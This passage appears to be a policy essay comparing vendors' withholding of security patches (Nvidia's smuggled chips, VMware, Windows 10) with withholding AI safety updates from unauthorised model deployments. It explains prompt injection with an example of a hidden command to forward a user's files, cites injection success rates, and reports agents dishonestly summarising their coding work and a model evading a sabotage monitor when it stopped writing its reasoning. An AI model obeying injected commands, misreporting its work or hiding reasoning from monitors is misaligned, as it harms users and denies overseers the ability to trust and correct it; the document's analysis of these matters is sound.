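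The last word of that statement is the important one here, because a company can refuse customer support and still publish its patches. Nvidia also had reasons to make smuggled chips sound useless. Members of Congress from both parties had proposed making suppliers track where chips go after sale. In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the accuracy of Nvidia's recent public statements about diversion in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, and asked the company to support a claim by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no evidence of it. Nvidia's statements are therefore good evidence of what it wanted buyers and officials to believe, but they don't establish which updates an owner in China would have to go without.

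### What an owner can get without a contract

The most important software for a GPU is its driver, the program through which the operating system uses the chip. Nvidia offers data-centre drivers on a public web page that covers the A100, the H100 and several newer models. Owners can also install drivers from Nvidia's software repositories, as its driver installation guide (2025) explains. The supported systems include KylinOS, a Chinese version of Linux. Nvidia has lawful customers in China, so this support isn't a sign that it is helping smugglers, but those customers would make it awkward to close the page to the whole country.

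Security fixes for drivers come the same way. In May 2026 Nvidia patched several flaws that could let someone with access to a machine take more control of it or read other people's data. OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, told its administrators to install the new versions and linked to the public driver page. Fixes for some other products are less openly available. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reported that users would find another set of fixes on either the driver page or Nvidia's licensing portal, depending on the product.

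In a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a user with no Nvidia support licence asked which of their seven groups of machines needed the May fix, and whether an isolated network needed it at all. The user looked after Dell servers with Nvidia chips for a financial company, on a network cut off from the internet. Dell had sent them to Nvidia.

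Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists the fixed driver versions, which is enough to answer most of the first question. For Linux, Nvidia had fixed the flaw in three driver branches, with versions 535.309.01, 580.159.03 and 595.71.05. Three of the seven groups, including one with eight H100s, already ran a later version, 580.173.02. Three others ran versions older than the fix for their branch. The last, also with H100s, used a branch with no fixed version listed, so it would probably have to move to another branch. The operator had evidently obtained recent drivers without a contract, but had nobody to tell them which machines were safe, and most of the machines were out of date.

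Firmware, the software stored inside the hardware, is harder to get. Nvidia distributes firmware for its own DGX H100 and H200 servers through its Enterprise Support Portal, according to its *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*. Owners of other companies' servers have to go to the manufacturer. In *Looking for NVIDIA DGX A100 System Firmware Update utility*, tniro asked how to update A100s in a Dell machine and was told that Dell would provide all support. In its *PowerEdge* instructions, Dell tells users to search its support site for the chip's name and download the file. Firmware updates for a smuggled server may therefore depend more on its manufacturer's policy than on Nvidia's.

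Nvidia does not restrict all of its firmware. Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (September 2025) sent owners to a developer page for fixes to the controllers that manage some of its servers. In *Where can I download the firmware for BlueField2 DPU controller?*, another forum user, Shu, got a link to a public bundle for an Nvidia network card, but found that it did not fit the card and learned that further help would depend on "entitlement".

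| What the owner needs | Where it comes from | Available without an Nvidia support contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre drivers and their security fixes | Public driver page or online repositories | Yes |
| Firmware for Nvidia's DGX H100 and H200 servers | Enterprise Support Portal | Apparently not |
| Chip firmware in other companies' servers | The server's manufacturer | Depends on the manufacturer |
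| Some server-controller fixes | Nvidia developer page | Apparently yes |
| Stable, regularly patched versions of Nvidia's AI software | Paid subscription | No |
| Diagnosis and advice | Support contract | No, apart from public forums |
| Replacement hardware | The seller or manufacturer, under warranty | Not for restricted chips in China |

An owner without a support contract can still download Nvidia's public drivers, although Nvidia's contracts suggest tighter limits. Nvidia's *GPU Expert Support Terms and Conditions* (2025) counts security patches as part of "Maintenance", which customers receive under a paid service contract. The customer must register where the equipment is installed, and support ends if the equipment passes to somebody else. Hardly any owner of a smuggled server could honestly meet both conditions. A customer who lets the contract lapse and later wants it back must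 also pay for the gap, and possibly a reinstatement fee.

Nvidia promises subscribers to its AI Enterprise software priority notice of security fixes. They can also choose versions that stay stable for nine months with monthly patches, or for three years with quarterly ones, so they don't have to adapt their programs to every new release. In an undated comparison, Nvidia found no critical or high-severity flaws in the subscription version of Triton, a program for running AI models, and nine high-severity flaws in the open-source version. Nvidia sells the subscription, so its comparison deserves some caution. The open-source version is still public, though, and an owner with good engineers can keep it up to date.

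The statement that smuggled chips get "no updates" is therefore too strong. In practice Nvidia, much like Microsoft, makes many security fixes available to anybody and reserves the more convenient services for customers. An owner who believed the statement might stop looking for patches, as might someone who saw Microsoft's piracy notices.

### The repair trade in Shenzhen

Nvidia's refusal to provide support matters most when hardware fails. In other countries, the company usually replaces chips that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years. In China, a small industry has grown up to repair them instead. Two repair firms in Shenzhen told Reuters that around a dozen companies offered the service by July 2025.

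One of the two firms had repaired Nvidia's gaming chips for 15 years and began taking AI chips in late 2024. Business was good enough that its owners set up a new company, which repaired up to 500 AI chips a month. It had a test room with space for 256 servers, where it could test repaired chips in conditions like the customer's. The second firm moved into repairs from renting out chips and could handle up to 200 a month. The work included testing software, repairing fans, tracing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. Many of the chips had been running day and night for years.

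These volumes are maximums supplied by the firms. They must also include some legally imported A100s, because that chip was on sale for more than two years before the ban. The H100s are better evidence of smuggling, since Washington banned them before they went on sale. Repairing either chip is legal in China, so these firms could advertise on social media, which a seller of cracked Windows licences could not safely do everywhere.

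The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per repair ($1,400 to $2,800). The second charged about 10 percent of the chip's original price. That makes it possible to estimate roughly what losing the warranty costs. Suppose that half of a buyer's chips fail within three years, that a local firm can repair four out of five of these at 10 percent of their price, and that the buyer has to replace the rest at full price. The expected cost per chip is

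0.5 × (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100%) = 14% of its price.

Only the 10 percent comes from Reuters. The failure rate is a guess, though the industry sources thought a chip generally ran for two to five years before it needed repair. If one chip in five failed, the cost would fall to about 6 percent. Neither figure includes server downtime, which could matter more to a company training a model.

On these assumptions, the refusal works like a moderate tax. It would deter a buyer who thought a smuggled chip was barely worth its price, but not one who badly needed it. Without repair firms, if every failed chip had to be replaced, the cost in the first case would be 50 percent. Repair firms therefore remove most of the pressure, even though they are not nearly as good a protection as a warranty. Their customers also carry most of the remaining risk, because the buyer takes most of the loss when a chip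 fails early.

### Smuggling after the refusals

Buyers did not stop after Nvidia began calling smuggled chips a losing proposition in July 2025. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between that month and January 2026, for $1.7 million. The number is very small, but C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and thought its findings almost certainly understated the trade.

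The largest prosecution involves a company in Southeast Asia that, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the final user. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for China, and at least $510 million worth went there over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

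The three defendants had all worked with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), which assembles servers around Nvidia's chips. One of them, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founded the company. Supermicro stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it was not a defendant. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors called a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

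The group allegedly fooled inspectors with non-working copies of the servers. The manufacturer's auditors visited in August 2025, and an American official followed in December. Both times, the group had put some or all of its thousands of copies in a warehouse. Before the official's visit, Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, then put them on the copies. Records still placed the real servers with an approved customer in Southeast Asia. A supplier that checked serial numbers before providing updates would probably have approved the smuggled servers.

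Other suppliers and officials stopped some deals before any chips moved. Gerut described a separate case in which three people allegedly tried to order 750 servers for $170 million through false buyers in Thailand. A company's compliance checks blocked the order, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. In a Florida case, prosecutors said that smugglers got 400 A100s to China, while law enforcement broke up two further attempts. Refusing to sell to suspicious buyers seems to have done more to stop smuggling than refusing to support the chips afterwards, although only the attempts that reached a court are visible.

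Nvidia appears to have reached a similar conclusion. In July 2026 it drew up a list of approved customers and sent staff to inspect data centres, Tom's Hardware reported. That month Taiwanese investigators detained one of its employees on suspicion of falsifying business documents. In August Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of a newer chip, the B300, according to *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* in Tom's Hardware.

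### Why continued smuggling does not settle the question

The refusal may still have deterred some buyers. Court cases and purchase records cover the people who bought chips anyway, so they can't show how many others considered it, worried about repairs and gave up.

Demand also grew over the same period, which can hide a real effect of the refusal. Suppose that 1,000 organisations in China would have bought smuggled chips in one year and 2,000 in the next. If the refusal deterred 30 percent of the 2,000, 1,400 would still buy. The number of buyers would rise by 40 percent even though the refusal had stopped 600 of them.

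The timing is not much help either. The $510 million of servers went to China before Nvidia's first public statement of July 2025, so that shipment is no evidence of whether the statement deterred anyone. And since Nvidia could not legally repair the chips before the statement or after it, no clear date separates a period with support from one without it. The best evidence would be a comparison between the price of a smuggled chip and that of the same chip under warranty. A large discount, after allowing for the cost of smuggling, would suggest that buyers cared about support.

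One piece of evidence suggests that buyers did not care very much about repairs. Traders told Reuters in July 2025 that Chinese demand was moving to the B200, a top model that Nvidia had only recently begun shipping in quantity. A server with eight of them cost more than 3 million yuan (about $420,000). Local firms knew how to fix older chips, so buyers worried about repairs would have had reason to prefer those, but buyers seem to have wanted speed more. Greg Thomas, who runs a firm that watches the grey market in chips, explained the trade to Gerut by saying that "the money is just too good."

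Refusing support can also be useful even if it stops no one from buying. If losing the warranty adds 14 percent to the cost of a chip, a fixed budget buys about 12 percent fewer chips, which an American official trying to slow Chinese AI development would count as a gain. It would not help a supplier that wanted to bring operators under supervision, because the buyers would pay more and remain hidden.

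### When the refused customers have valid licences

Two software companies have withheld patches from people who did nothing wrong. VMware makes software that lets one physical server run many virtual machines, so a flaw in it can expose everything on the server. Broadcom bought VMware in November 2023 and within weeks stopped selling perpetual licences, which customers paid for once and could use indefinitely. Customers would have to subscribe to keep getting support.

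Broadcom's exception looks much like Microsoft's. In April 2024 its chief executive, Hock Tan, promised that customers whose support had lapsed would still get free patches for zero-day flaws (those that attackers find before a fix exists) in supported versions of vSphere, the main server product. In July 2025, however, some of these customers could not download fixes that subscribers already had, and Broadcom said a separate release for them would follow. A late exemption protects customers much less than a prompt one, because attackers can study the subscribers' patch while the other customers can only try to block access to the flaw.

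Independent support firms can help with that, and with configuration and advice, but they don't have VMware's source code and can't easily replace its patches. An organisation that runs thousands of virtual machines can switch to other software, but only slowly. The Dutch agency that manages the country's main roads and waterways sued, and in June 2025 a judge in The Hague ordered Broadcom to keep supporting the agency's systems for up to two years while it switched. Broadcom's refusal put pressure on customers because they already depended on VMware. Some subscribed and some began to leave, but Broadcom also made large changes to price and packaging at the same time, so it's hard to say how much the loss of patches influenced them. The customers and everyone whose data was on their servers bore the risk.

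Microsoft took a milder approach when it ended free patches for most editions of Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, for paid and pirated copies alike. Businesses could buy another year of patches for $61 per computer, with the price doubling in each of the next two years. Households could get patches until 13 October 2026 for $30, or for free if they backed up their settings to a Microsoft account. In the European Economic Area, Microsoft dropped the charge and the backup condition after consumer groups objected, but owners still had to sign in with a Microsoft account.

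Windows 10 users had better alternatives than VMware's customers. Many could move to Windows 11 for free, although millions of older computers did not meet its requirements. Others could use 0patch, a small Slovenian service that writes its own fixes for Windows flaws, so Pescatore's claim that patches come only from Microsoft is no longer quite true. A volunteer or a small company can't fix every flaw Microsoft would, but it can fix some of the most dangerous ones.

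The free option for households is the closest of these cases to what an AI developer might try. Microsoft asked for an account and a connection instead of money, and accepting took about ten minutes. People who ignored the offer put others at risk as well as themselves. But anyone with a legitimate copy could accept it, whereas the owner of a smuggled H100 could never accept a similar one.

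## Which AI updates resemble a security patch

Microsoft, Broadcom and Nvidia each withheld something that protected the user's own equipment. Users wanted it for their own benefit, so withholding it could put pressure on them. An AI safety update, which is any change to a model, its filters or its serving software that aims to reduce harm, doesn't always benefit the operator in this way. Some updates protect the operator, but others protect everyone else from the operator, and an operator with bad intentions will willingly go without those.

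Operators want some AI updates but not others. Most AI updates fix the software that runs a model, improve resistance to hidden instructions, strengthen refusals and filters, or correct a model's own misbehaviour when it works as an agent.

### Fixes to serving software

A model's weights are a large file of numbers. They do nothing until a program loads them, passes requests to the model and returns its answers. This serving software has the same kinds of flaws as other software, and ordinary patches fix them.

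In November 2026 the maintainers of llama.cpp, a free program that runs models on laptops and company servers, fixed a flaw that let a stranger crash an exposed server or run code on it. Faisal (2026) reported a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*. The flaw was in an optional component that spreads a model's work across several machines. It normally checked that copied data would fit the memory set aside for it, but skipped the check when the destination was an empty block of data. The maintainers released the corrected version, which did not require new model weights, two days before the security firm VulnCheck disclosed the flaw.

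A month earlier, the makers of vLLM, another serving program, had fixed a flaw that let outsiders use up a server's memory, according to Ferris's *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (2026). In August, Nvidia patched NemoClaw, its software for running AI agents. Researchers had shown that they could get through it to Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and make lasting changes to a model's behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

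Fixes like these benefit the operator most and harm only the attacker. Without them, a stranger can read the operator's data, use the computing power, tamper with the model, or use the server to attack other people, as botnet owners do. These updates protect the operator in the same way as a Windows patch, and nearly every operator has reason to want them.

A model developer can seldom withhold fixes for the software that runs models, because volunteers and other companies write most of it and publish the fixes for everyone. Many exposed servers also have a problem that no patch would solve. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the security firm Rapid7 examined 7,675 Ollama servers that were open to the internet and found signs of strangers on 4,209 of them (55 percent). On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded models from a bare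 internet address. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but it requires no password, so once the owner opens it to the internet, anyone can use, copy or add models. Those owners needed advice about a setting more than an update.

### Resistance to hidden instructions

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding a command, such as an order to forward the user's files to a certain address, in a web page, email or document that the model reads. If the model follows the command, the attacker has hijacked it without breaking into any system.

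Developers can train models to resist prompt injection. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, which replaced it in July 2026. None succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it used a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* took these figures from Anthropic's system card, the report a developer publishes about its tests of a new model.

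An operator who misses such an update keeps the weaknesses of an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.6. When that model operated a computer through its screen, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with additional safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance, an attacker would have a 98 percent chance of succeeding within 20 attempts. The lower figure after 200 suggests that some tasks were hard to hijack however often attackers tried, while others could be hijacked quickly. Attackers can repeat attempts with little effort, so a modest weakness matters more the longer an operator stays on the old version.

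This kind of update also benefits the operator and the people whose information the model handles. Its effect is similar to that of a Windows patch, although the developer usually has to deliver most of it by retraining the model.

### Stronger refusals and filters

A developer can train a model to decline dangerous requests, and can also add a filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Both are public-protecting updates because they mainly protect people other than the operator.

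In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A criminal who wants help with an attack would prefer the form without these safeguards, but so might an honest biologist whose work they block because it resembles a dangerous task.

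In *Patching LLMs Like Software* (2025), Arif, Murugesan and colleagues at IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute tested the effect of a small safety update on language models. The update reduced the toxicity of text from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, by 69 percent on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. In another test, models that had become too compliant received 320 harmful requests, and with the update they refused about as reliably as a safer model did.

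An operator that lacks an update like this may never notice, because someone else receives the abuse or the fraudulent email. The main exception is an operator that lets the public use its model. A company with a chatbot on its website doesn't want it to insult customers or tell them how to commit a crime, and may want stronger refusals to protect its reputation.

New safeguards aren't always stricter, either. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Anthropic began allowing users at every access level to search source code for security flaws with Opus 5, while still blocking the same search on compiled programs. Many operators would want such a change because it lets them do more.

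### Corrections to an agent's own misbehaviour

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing code, sending messages or changing files. It can do harm without any attacker, for example by taking a shortcut that its operator forbade or reporting that a job is finished when it isn't.

The agency Digital Applied (2026) used the system card for Claude Fable 5 to compare two Anthropic models. Fable 5 summarised its coding work dishonestly in 4.6 percent of cases, compared with 65.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet models are smaller and cheaper, so the difference probably overstates what a single update would achieve. Still, an operator left with the older behaviour would have to check nearly everything the agent reported.

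Operators gain from an agent that tells them the truth, so most would want this correction. But the same model gives less protection to an operator who doesn't monitor it. In a test of covert sabotage, a monitor that read Fable 5's written reasoning caught every attempt, but it missed 9.2 percent when the model stopped writing its reasoning out.

Corrections to an agent's conduct towards other people are less attractive to some operators. All operators benefit from an agent that won't lie to them, but its refusal to lie to strangers on their behalf is a problem for operators who make a living by deceiving people.

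### A clinic and a fraud group

Suppose a clinic and a fraud group each run an unauthorised copy of the same model. The clinic bought a server from a reseller who said its model was licensed. It uses the model to read referral letters, draft replies and organise patient records. The fraud group got the weights from a stranger, and its agent looks up victims, writes to them and tracks their payments.

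| Update | The clinic | The fraud group |
|---|---|---|
| Serving software fix | Wants it, because the server holds patient records | Wants it, because rivals or police could break in |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Wants it, because anyone can send the clinic a letter | Wants it, because a victim's reply could contain a trap |
| Stronger refusals and filters | Doesn't mind them, and wants them if patients use the model directly | Doesn't want them, because they would block its work |
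| An agent that reports honestly to its operator | Wants it | Wants it |
| An agent that won't deceive other people | Doesn't mind | Doesn't want it |

If the developer withholds every update from both, the clinic's agent stays easier to hijack. If 200 outsiders a year each made 15 attempts to hijack it, about 11 would succeed at the rate Gray Swan measured for Opus 4.8, and about four at the rate for Opus 5. The seven additional hijackings would harm the clinic and its patients, who don't know which model reads their letters.

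The fraud group also loses some protection. An investigator might occasionally be able to turn the group's own agent against it, which a supporter of withholding could count as a benefit. But another criminal could do the same, and would then hold the details of everyone the group had defrauded. Withholding stronger safeguards does not hurt the group, because it would never have installed them.

The clinic might well register with the developer to get its updates, especially if registration was free and quick. Microsoft's free year of Windows 10 patches suggests that a modest condition can be reasonable. The fraud group, however, has strong reasons not to identify itself. Withholding updates therefore mostly puts pressure on operators who were fairly harmless to begin with, and does little to protect the public from the most dangerous ones.

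For the public's sake, the developer should want the fraud group to install the stronger refusals. Withholding them removes the small chance that the group will install them by accident, for example because it updates everything automatically or because the refusals come in the same file as something it wants.

### When the update is a better model

A Windows patch usually replaces a few files and leaves the rest of the system unchanged, but a model update is often a complete new set of weights. Training changes weights throughout the model, and a developer normally works on many things at once, so safety improvements and new abilities arrive together.

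Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, with gains in coding, computer use, long office tasks, mathematics and science. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, also called it substantially stronger across the board. An operator who received Opus 5 for its resistance to hidden instructions would also get these gains. Fable 5 showed the same pattern a month earlier. Attacks with hidden instructions succeeded against it 0.41 percent of the time in coding tasks, compared with 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8, while its score on a difficult coding test rose from 13.4 percent to 29.3 percent, according to Digital Applied.

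Anthropic does not release the weights of these models, so an unauthorised copy could exist only if someone stole them. But the same thing happens with open-weight models whenever a developer publishes a new version that is both safer and more capable.

A more capable model can also be more dangerous when misused. NeuralTrust described Opus 5 as nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding security flaws, but well behind it at exploiting them. Thezvi attributed Opus 5's weakness in cyberattacks partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid the relevant training. So a developer has some control over which abilities an update adds, but the update would still make the model more useful to the fraud group.

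The newer model is not safer in every respect. NeuralTrust noted that Opus 5 sometimes gave more operational detail than it should, and that it was more vulnerable to requests presented as fiction or role play. Replacing the whole model can therefore better protect the operator from hidden instructions but leave the public slightly less protected from some operators.

The effect on an operator's incentives is easy to write down. Let s be the value of the protection that an update gives the operator, q the value of better performance, r the loss from new refusals, and t the cost of testing and installing it. The operator wants the update if

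s + q > r + t,

and refusing it costs the operator s + q − r − t.

The figures in this example are invented and are in thousands of dollars a year. For the clinic, the new model's protection is worth 5, its better performance is worth 20, its refusals cost nothing, and testing it costs 4, so the clinic loses 21 by declining it. If the developer could supply the protection alone, in a small patch that cost 1 to test, the clinic would lose only 4 by declining the patch. For the fraud group, the protection is worth 2 and the performance 30, but installation costs 1 and the refusals would cost 25 in lost business. The group loses 6 by declining the complete model, or nearly 31 if it can cheaply remove the new refusals by retraining. If the developer offered the refusals alone, the group would lose 26 by installing them, so it would decline.

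In both cases, most of the pressure comes from withholding better performance. That is a good reason to keep a new model from operators the developer hasn't authorised, just as Schneier accepted that Microsoft could keep new features from pirates. It doesn't justify withholding the fix as well if the developer can release it separately. Internet Explorer 7 also combined a new product with a protection, but the combination mattered less because a browser didn't make its users any better at committing fraud.

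### Supplying the fix without the better model

Fixes to serving software can be completely separated from the model's weights. An operator can install the corrected llama.cpp and run exactly the same model as before. Advisories, which describe a problem and how to avoid it, are even easier to separate. Rapid7's findings can be summarized in a sentence or two of advice about Ollama's settings, which anybody can publish.

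Some changes to a model's behaviour also need no new weights. Anthropic found some child safety weaknesses in Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and addressed most of them by changing the system prompt, the written instructions that claude.ai places before each conversation. It deferred training-based fixes to later models. The model lacks this protection when used without that system prompt. NeuralTrust reported that Opus 5's safety results were consistently better with claude.ai's system prompt than without it, and that Anthropic advised other companies building on the model to add comparable safeguards.

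Filters are also easy to separate from the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic can evidently strengthen the safeguards without replacing the model. A developer could publish a filter as a separate small model, like Meta's LlamaGuard-3, which Arif and colleagues used to judge whether answers were safe. But publishing a filter lets attackers test requests against it in private until one gets through, much as they study a software patch.

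Small additions to the weights are the most interesting possibility because they can change what the model itself does. Arif and colleagues designed such an addition for a developer that has a safer model but doesn't want to distribute it.

A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers before working on it. In the version of Llama 2 that they used, each list has 4,096 numbers. Their patch consists of 50 extra lists, which the operator's software places in front of every request. The lists don't correspond to any words. Training finds whatever values make the old model behave most like the safer one. If M is the old model, M′ the safer one, P the patch and x a request, the aim is to choose P so that

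M(P, x) is as close as possible to M′(x)

over a large number of requests. They did this in two stages. In the first, the patched model learned to reproduce the safer model's answers. In the second, they showed it pairs of answers, one from each model, and adjusted P to make the safer answer more likely and the old one less so. They discarded pairs in which the two answers were about equally safe, or in which the better one was still unsafe. The old model's own weights never changed.

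The patch consists of fifty lists of 4,096 numbers, or 204,800 in total, which is about 0.003 percent of the model's nearly 7 billion. At two bytes per number, the patch takes up 0.4 megabytes and the model more than 13 gigabytes. The developer needs only the safer model's answers to make the patch, so it can keep that model's weights to itself. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed after the toxicity patch, as a developer would want if it were trying to pass on safer behaviour without better performance.

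The patch was compared with LoRA, a common method that adds small corrections inside the model. A LoRA update with 40 million numbers cut toxicity by 73 percent, against 69 percent for the patch, but it slowed the model by 24 percent, against 2.5 percent for the patch. A smaller LoRA update, with 2.5 million numbers, did exactly as well as the patch.

The method is much less convincing for fixing more than one problem at a time. The abstract calls the patches composable, but the paper's results for combining a toxicity patch with a gender bias patch were mostly poor.

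| Patch on Llama 2 | Difficult prompts that produced toxic text |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% |
| Average of the toxicity and bias patches | 100% |
| Bias patch trained on top of the toxicity patch | 83% |
| One patch trained on toxicity, then on both | 58% |

Averaging the two patches removed all the protection against toxicity. Training one patch on toxicity and then on a mixture of both problems worked best, but it still lost part of the first improvement. Windows users can install dozens of patches and expect the old ones to keep working, but a developer using this method would have to retrain a single patch for each new problem and check that the earlier fixes had survived.

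Arif and colleagues tested toxicity, bias and harmful requests on fairly small models. They did not test hidden instructions or the behavior of agents, the problems a clinic would most want a small patch to fix. The patch might also work less well for an operator who has retrained the model, because the developer made it for the original version.

| Form of the fix | What it can correct | Does a better model come with it? | How an operator leaves it out |
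|---|---|---|---|
| Patch to serving software | Flaws in the program | No | Keeps the old version |
| Advisory | Unsafe settings and known weaknesses | No | Ignores it |
| System prompt | Some of the model's behaviour | No | Deletes the text |
| Separate filter | Dangerous requests and answers | No | Doesn't run it |
| Small addition to the weights | Toxicity, bias and weak refusals, so far | Hardly | Doesn't load it |
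| Complete new weights | Any of the model's behaviour | Usually | Keeps the old weights, or retrains the new ones |

Almost every form of update that avoids handing over a better model is also very easy to leave out. This is no problem for the clinic, which wants the fixes that protect it, but the fraud group would delete the filter. If the developer instead builds the refusals into a complete new model, the group has to accept them to get the better performance, at least until someone retrains the model to remove them. With updates that protect the public, developers therefore have to choose between withholding better performance and making the protection harder to remove, a trade-off that barely arises with updates that protect the operator. Protection against hidden instructions is limited by a technical problem, because safeguards added to a model may not be enough without better training.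 Additional safeguards lowered the success rate of repeated attacks on Opus 4.6 only from 78.6 to 57.1 percent, so an operator who got them without a better-trained model would still have been vulnerable.

### Licences that required the latest version

Some developers have required users to update, which is the opposite of withholding updates. The best-known example comes from BigScience, an open research project that produced the language model BLOOM in 2022. Its licences allowed anyone to use and modify a model but prohibited certain uses. Clause 7 of the general version, dated 18 August (BigScience, 2022), reads: "You shall undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model." The licensor also reserved the right to update the model electronically, change its output through updates, and restrict any use that broke the licence, remotely if necessary.

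The RAIL Initiative, the group behind this family of licences, says in its *FAQ* that BigScience intended the clause for emergencies, when a critical failure could lead to unforeseen harm. Users would then have to make an effort to move to a version that fixed the failure. But the clause itself did not mention emergencies, and some people in the field pointed out that it could oblige users to bear the cost of every new version, even one of lower quality.

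A lawyer writing for the software company Sonar called it in some ways the licence's "most radical clause". The clause gave an outsider control over systems that a business was already running, and he expected many companies to object to that more than to the ethical restrictions. It also had no provision for modified models, so it was unclear whether a function added by a user should survive an official update that deliberately blocked it.

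Later licences soon dropped the duty. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, criticised what he saw as a legal loophole in these licences and proposed a replacement called OpenRAIL++, according to Class Central's *The New AI Model Licenses Have a Legal Loophole*. Its main change was to delete part of clause 7. The *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), dated 24 November, kept only the right to restrict uses that broke the licence. BigCode, a project that built a model for writing software, also left the duty out of its licence, which OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* dates to May 2023. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis and Danish Contractor, who had helped present the BigScience licence the year before, were among the BigCode licence's authors.

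BigCode also acknowledged that its model had no built-in mechanism for remote restriction, so the licensor could use its right to cut somebody off only if they used the model through an online service. In 2022 the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* had presented remote restriction as one way to enforce the terms.

Google included a similar duty in the terms for its Gemma open-weight models, released on 21 February 2024. The programmer Simon Willison noticed the same day that the terms required users to "make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma" (Willison, 2024). He objected that one of the main benefits of running your own model is that nobody can update it and break prompts you have carefully tested. He then found that Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, had the same clause as BigScience.

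Users' duty to update lasted less than six weeks. The version of Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* dated 1 April 2024 states only that "Google may update Gemma from time to time". The current version, last changed on 1 April 2026, keeps that sentence and doesn't require users to adopt the updates. These terms no longer cover the newest models. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the model's release under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that doesn't require anyone to update.

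These licences were always unlikely to restrain the fraud group, whatever their terms. The lawyer at Sonar expected hospitals to obey restrictions because they have large compliance teams, and expected serial harassers to ignore restrictions because they don't read licences. Developers have few ways to find out which users comply. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) found that 12.1 percent of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had licences that restricted their use, and argued that tools for tracking compliance were urgently needed.

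The objections to clause 7 are evidence of what ordinary operators want. Willison was a responsible user, and he still valued being able to stay on an old version. A clinic that had spent months checking how its model read referral letters could reasonably feel the same about an entirely new set of weights, even one that resisted hidden instructions better. In the terms used above, t can be larger than s. BigScience required users to update because it expected that some wouldn't bother, whereas a developer that withholds updates has to assume that users want them enough to give something up.

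## Which unverified AI deployments a developer can reach

BigScience could write a duty to update into its licence, but it couldn't install a new version on anybody's computer. A developer that wants to withhold updates needs more control. It has to be the only practical source of the update and know which copies belong to operators it has authorised. Microsoft met both conditions fairly well for Windows, despite the leaked keys. Whether an AI developer can meet them depends mostly on whose computers the model runs on.

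Microsoft also made its rule public, whereas no AI developer appears to have published a policy on safety updates for unauthorised copies of its models. Applying the Windows precedent to AI developers is therefore an inference, and their private plans could differ considerably.

| Deployment | Who installs updates | What the developer can see | Can it withhold a fix? | Can it stop the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
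| Account on a hosted service | The developer | Requests and account details, but not always the real user | Yes, with little point | Yes |
| Licensed copy on a customer's machines | The customer | Whatever the contract and the software provide for | Yes | Only if the software needs the developer's permission to run |
| Copy on an isolated government network | The government, after its own tests | Almost nothing | Only by refusing the next version | No |
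| Open-weight model | Each operator | Downloads, and servers exposed to the internet | Only from everybody | No |
| Stolen weights | The thief, or the thief's customers | Nothing, unless the copy surfaces | Yes, by doing nothing | No |

### Accounts on a hosted service

Most people use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface, while the model runs on computers that belong to the developer or a cloud company, so the users never receive the weights. When the developer retrains the model, tightens a filter or patches the serving software, it can apply the change to every user at once, including those who signed up under a false name.

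Those users can still be unverified. A person can open an account under someone else's identity, connect through a server in another country, or buy access from a reseller whose own account is genuine. The developer usually has the requests, payment details and IP address, but can't always tell from these who is using the model.

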